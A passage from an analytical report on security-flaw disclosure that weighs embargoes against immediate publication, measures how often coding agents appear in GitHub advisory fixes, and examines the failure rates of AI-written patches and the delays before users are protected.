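The disagreement turns largely on how likely an attacker is to find the flaw during the embargo. Suppose that this chance is *p* and that an attacker who finds the flaw can use it for an average of *d* days before the fix. With an embargo, users face an average of *pd* days of risk before the fix. If the project publishes the report at once, they face *f* days, the time it takes to write and release a fix in public. The embargo is better when:

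p < f / d

Suppose, using invented figures, that a project needs 30 days to fix a flaw in private and 10 days in public, because more people can help. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw during the embargo. If rediscovery is equally likely at any point in the embargo, an attacker who finds the flaw has 15 days on average to use it, and the embargo is better as long as *p* is below 67%. If attackers find it right at the start, they have 30 days and the threshold falls to 33%. Chromium's rediscoveries were concentrated in the first days, which makes the lower threshold more relevant. But if working in public saves no time, the embargo is better at any value of *p* below 100%.

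The calculation counts a day when one attacker knows about a flaw the same as a day when everyone does. This makes embargoes look worse than they are, because publication would usually bring more attacks.

Before the recent surge, estimates of rediscovery were low. The fitted curve for Chromium implied about 9% over 90 days, and Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate of 5.7% a year for flaws that their finders kept secret. Maintainers' accounts from 2026 suggest much more overlap:

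- Bagnall estimated that people had reported "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once.
- Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, saw several independent groups that use AI report the same flaw during an embargo.
- Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, saw different groups report the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix.

These are impressions from busy projects, and only Bagnall gave a number. He didn't say how far apart the duplicates arrived, so his figure of a third isn't a rate for any particular length of embargo. It also counts only people who reported the flaw. Attackers who find a flaw don't report it, so the true rate of rediscovery is higher. But many of the people who sent duplicates may never have intended any harm, which would make the chance of an attack lower.

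Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, that three parties reported within six weeks and that attackers tried to exploit before the embargo ended in October 2026. One case can't show how often this happens, and the attackers might have learned of the flaw from a leak. Linux maintainers have already changed their rules to ask people to treat a bug found with AI as public.

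Projects could measure *p* much better than they do now by recording the date of every duplicate report, whether the reporters worked independently, and any sign of an attack before the fix. Until they do, it is hard to defend either a fixed 90-day embargo for easily found flaws in famous projects or immediate publication for a small project whose users update by hand.

### Coding agents in security fixes

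Faster fixes would shorten the period that an embargo has to cover, and developers increasingly use AI to write them. *Agents on the Patch Path* looked for signs of coding agents in the code changes that GitHub's reviewed advisories cite. The study searched the histories of 7,643 repositories for messages crediting an agent, agents' account names, and new instruction or configuration files for agents. An advisory counted only if it cited the exact code change that contained the evidence.

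This gave 498 advisories. Two of the researchers checked them and removed 29 because the supposed agent was a human contributor named Devin, which is also the name of a coding agent. In 448 of the remaining 469, the cited change credited an agent directly. For the other 21, the only evidence was that the change added instruction or configuration files for an agent, perhaps alongside the fix itself.

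| Period | Advisories with signs of an agent | Share of reviewed advisories |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 0.05% |
| 2025 | 36 | 1.0% |
| January to 23 September 2026 | 431 | 4.1% |

From July to September 2026, the monthly share was between 6.4% and 9.9%. Claude appeared in 306 of the 448 direct credits, Copilot in 57 and Cursor in 42, but these numbers partly reflect which tools add a credit automatically. The true share of AI-assisted fixes is probably higher, because developers can leave the credit out and some ways of merging code delete it. But a credit doesn't prove that the agent wrote the fix, because an advisory may also cite a test or a related change.

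Developers used agents for serious flaws as well as minor ones. About 53% of the 469 advisories were high or critical in severity, compared with 50% of others published in the same months. Server-side request forgery was about twice as common among the 469, at 11.1% against 5.4%, perhaps because of the kinds of projects that adopted agents early.

The researchers also measured how long GitHub took to review each advisory after publication. Advisories with signs of an agent waited an average of 22.0 days, compared with 19.5 for others from the same months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they compared projects' own advisories from the same week, those with signs of an agent waited slightly longer, a median of 7.4 days compared with 5.3.

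AI-assisted fixes moved through GitHub's growing queue no faster than others. Among projects' own advisories without signs of an agent, the median wait rose from 0.4 days for those published in January to 41.4 days for those published in September. The wait is measured from the advisory's publication, so it can't show whether agents helped developers write patches sooner.

### How often AI-written patches fail

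Estimates of the failure rate depend heavily on what counts as success. In a benchmark cited by Lbath and colleagues, three recent models fixed 80% to 84% of real flaws. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from one programme that sends AI-assisted fixes to open-source projects. Linux kernel maintainers merged all the patches submitted from one agent, but it had the easier job of adapting existing fixes to older versions.

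OpenAI reports a much better figure for its Defense Factory, a system that finds and fixes flaws for selected partners, where developers later reversed only 0.53% of the fixes. But developers usually reverse a change because it broke something, so they may keep a patch that blocks the reported attack but leaves another route open. Incomplete fixes were common in agent software well before AI wrote many of the fixes. In an older study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely.

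A second model could check the patches. On one benchmark, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading of a fix 85% of the time. Suppose that 20 of 100 AI-written patches are faulty and that the judge is wrong about 15% of both good and faulty ones. It would accept 68 good patches and three faulty ones, so about 4% of those accepted would be faulty. It would also reject 12 good patches, which someone would have to recheck. More faulty patches would get through if the judge tended to miss the same problems as the model that wrote them, which is a real danger when the two models are similar.

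### Where the time goes

Writing the patch is often a small part of the delay between reporting a flaw and protecting users. The first four rows of the next table are invented. The last row uses a figure that Lbath and colleagues cite from earlier research, in which silent updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines.

| Stage | Patch written by a person | Patch written with AI |
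|---|---|---|
| Triage | 15 days | 15 days |
| Writing the patch | 4 days | Half a day |
| Review and testing | 5 days | 5 days |
| Waiting for a release | 7 days | 7 days |
| Half of users updated | 27 days | 27 days |
| Total | 58 days | 54.5 days |

AI makes the coding eight times as fast here but shortens the total time by only 6%. In the same research, manual updates took 41 days to reach half of the machines. Moving a program from manual to silent updates would therefore save 14 days, four times as much as the faster coding saves. Many organisations are slower still. Lbath and colleagues cite the telecoms company Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025.

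An attacker who starts from a published fix doesn't have to wait for triage, a release or users to update. If AI cuts the time to build an exploit from five days to five hours, the attacker can strike almost five days sooner. The same gain in coding speed can therefore help attackers more than defenders, at least for flaws that someone wants to exploit.

Defenders gain more when one organisation controls the whole process. Google's staff triage reports about Chrome, write and review the fixes, and send updates to users automatically. In 2026, they fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, and flaws from reports that named an AI system as the finder in 16 to 26 days. Better evidence in those reports may explain part of the difference. A maintainer of an agent framework could use the same models to write a patch just as quickly, but would still have to wait for each company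 running the framework to install it on its own servers.
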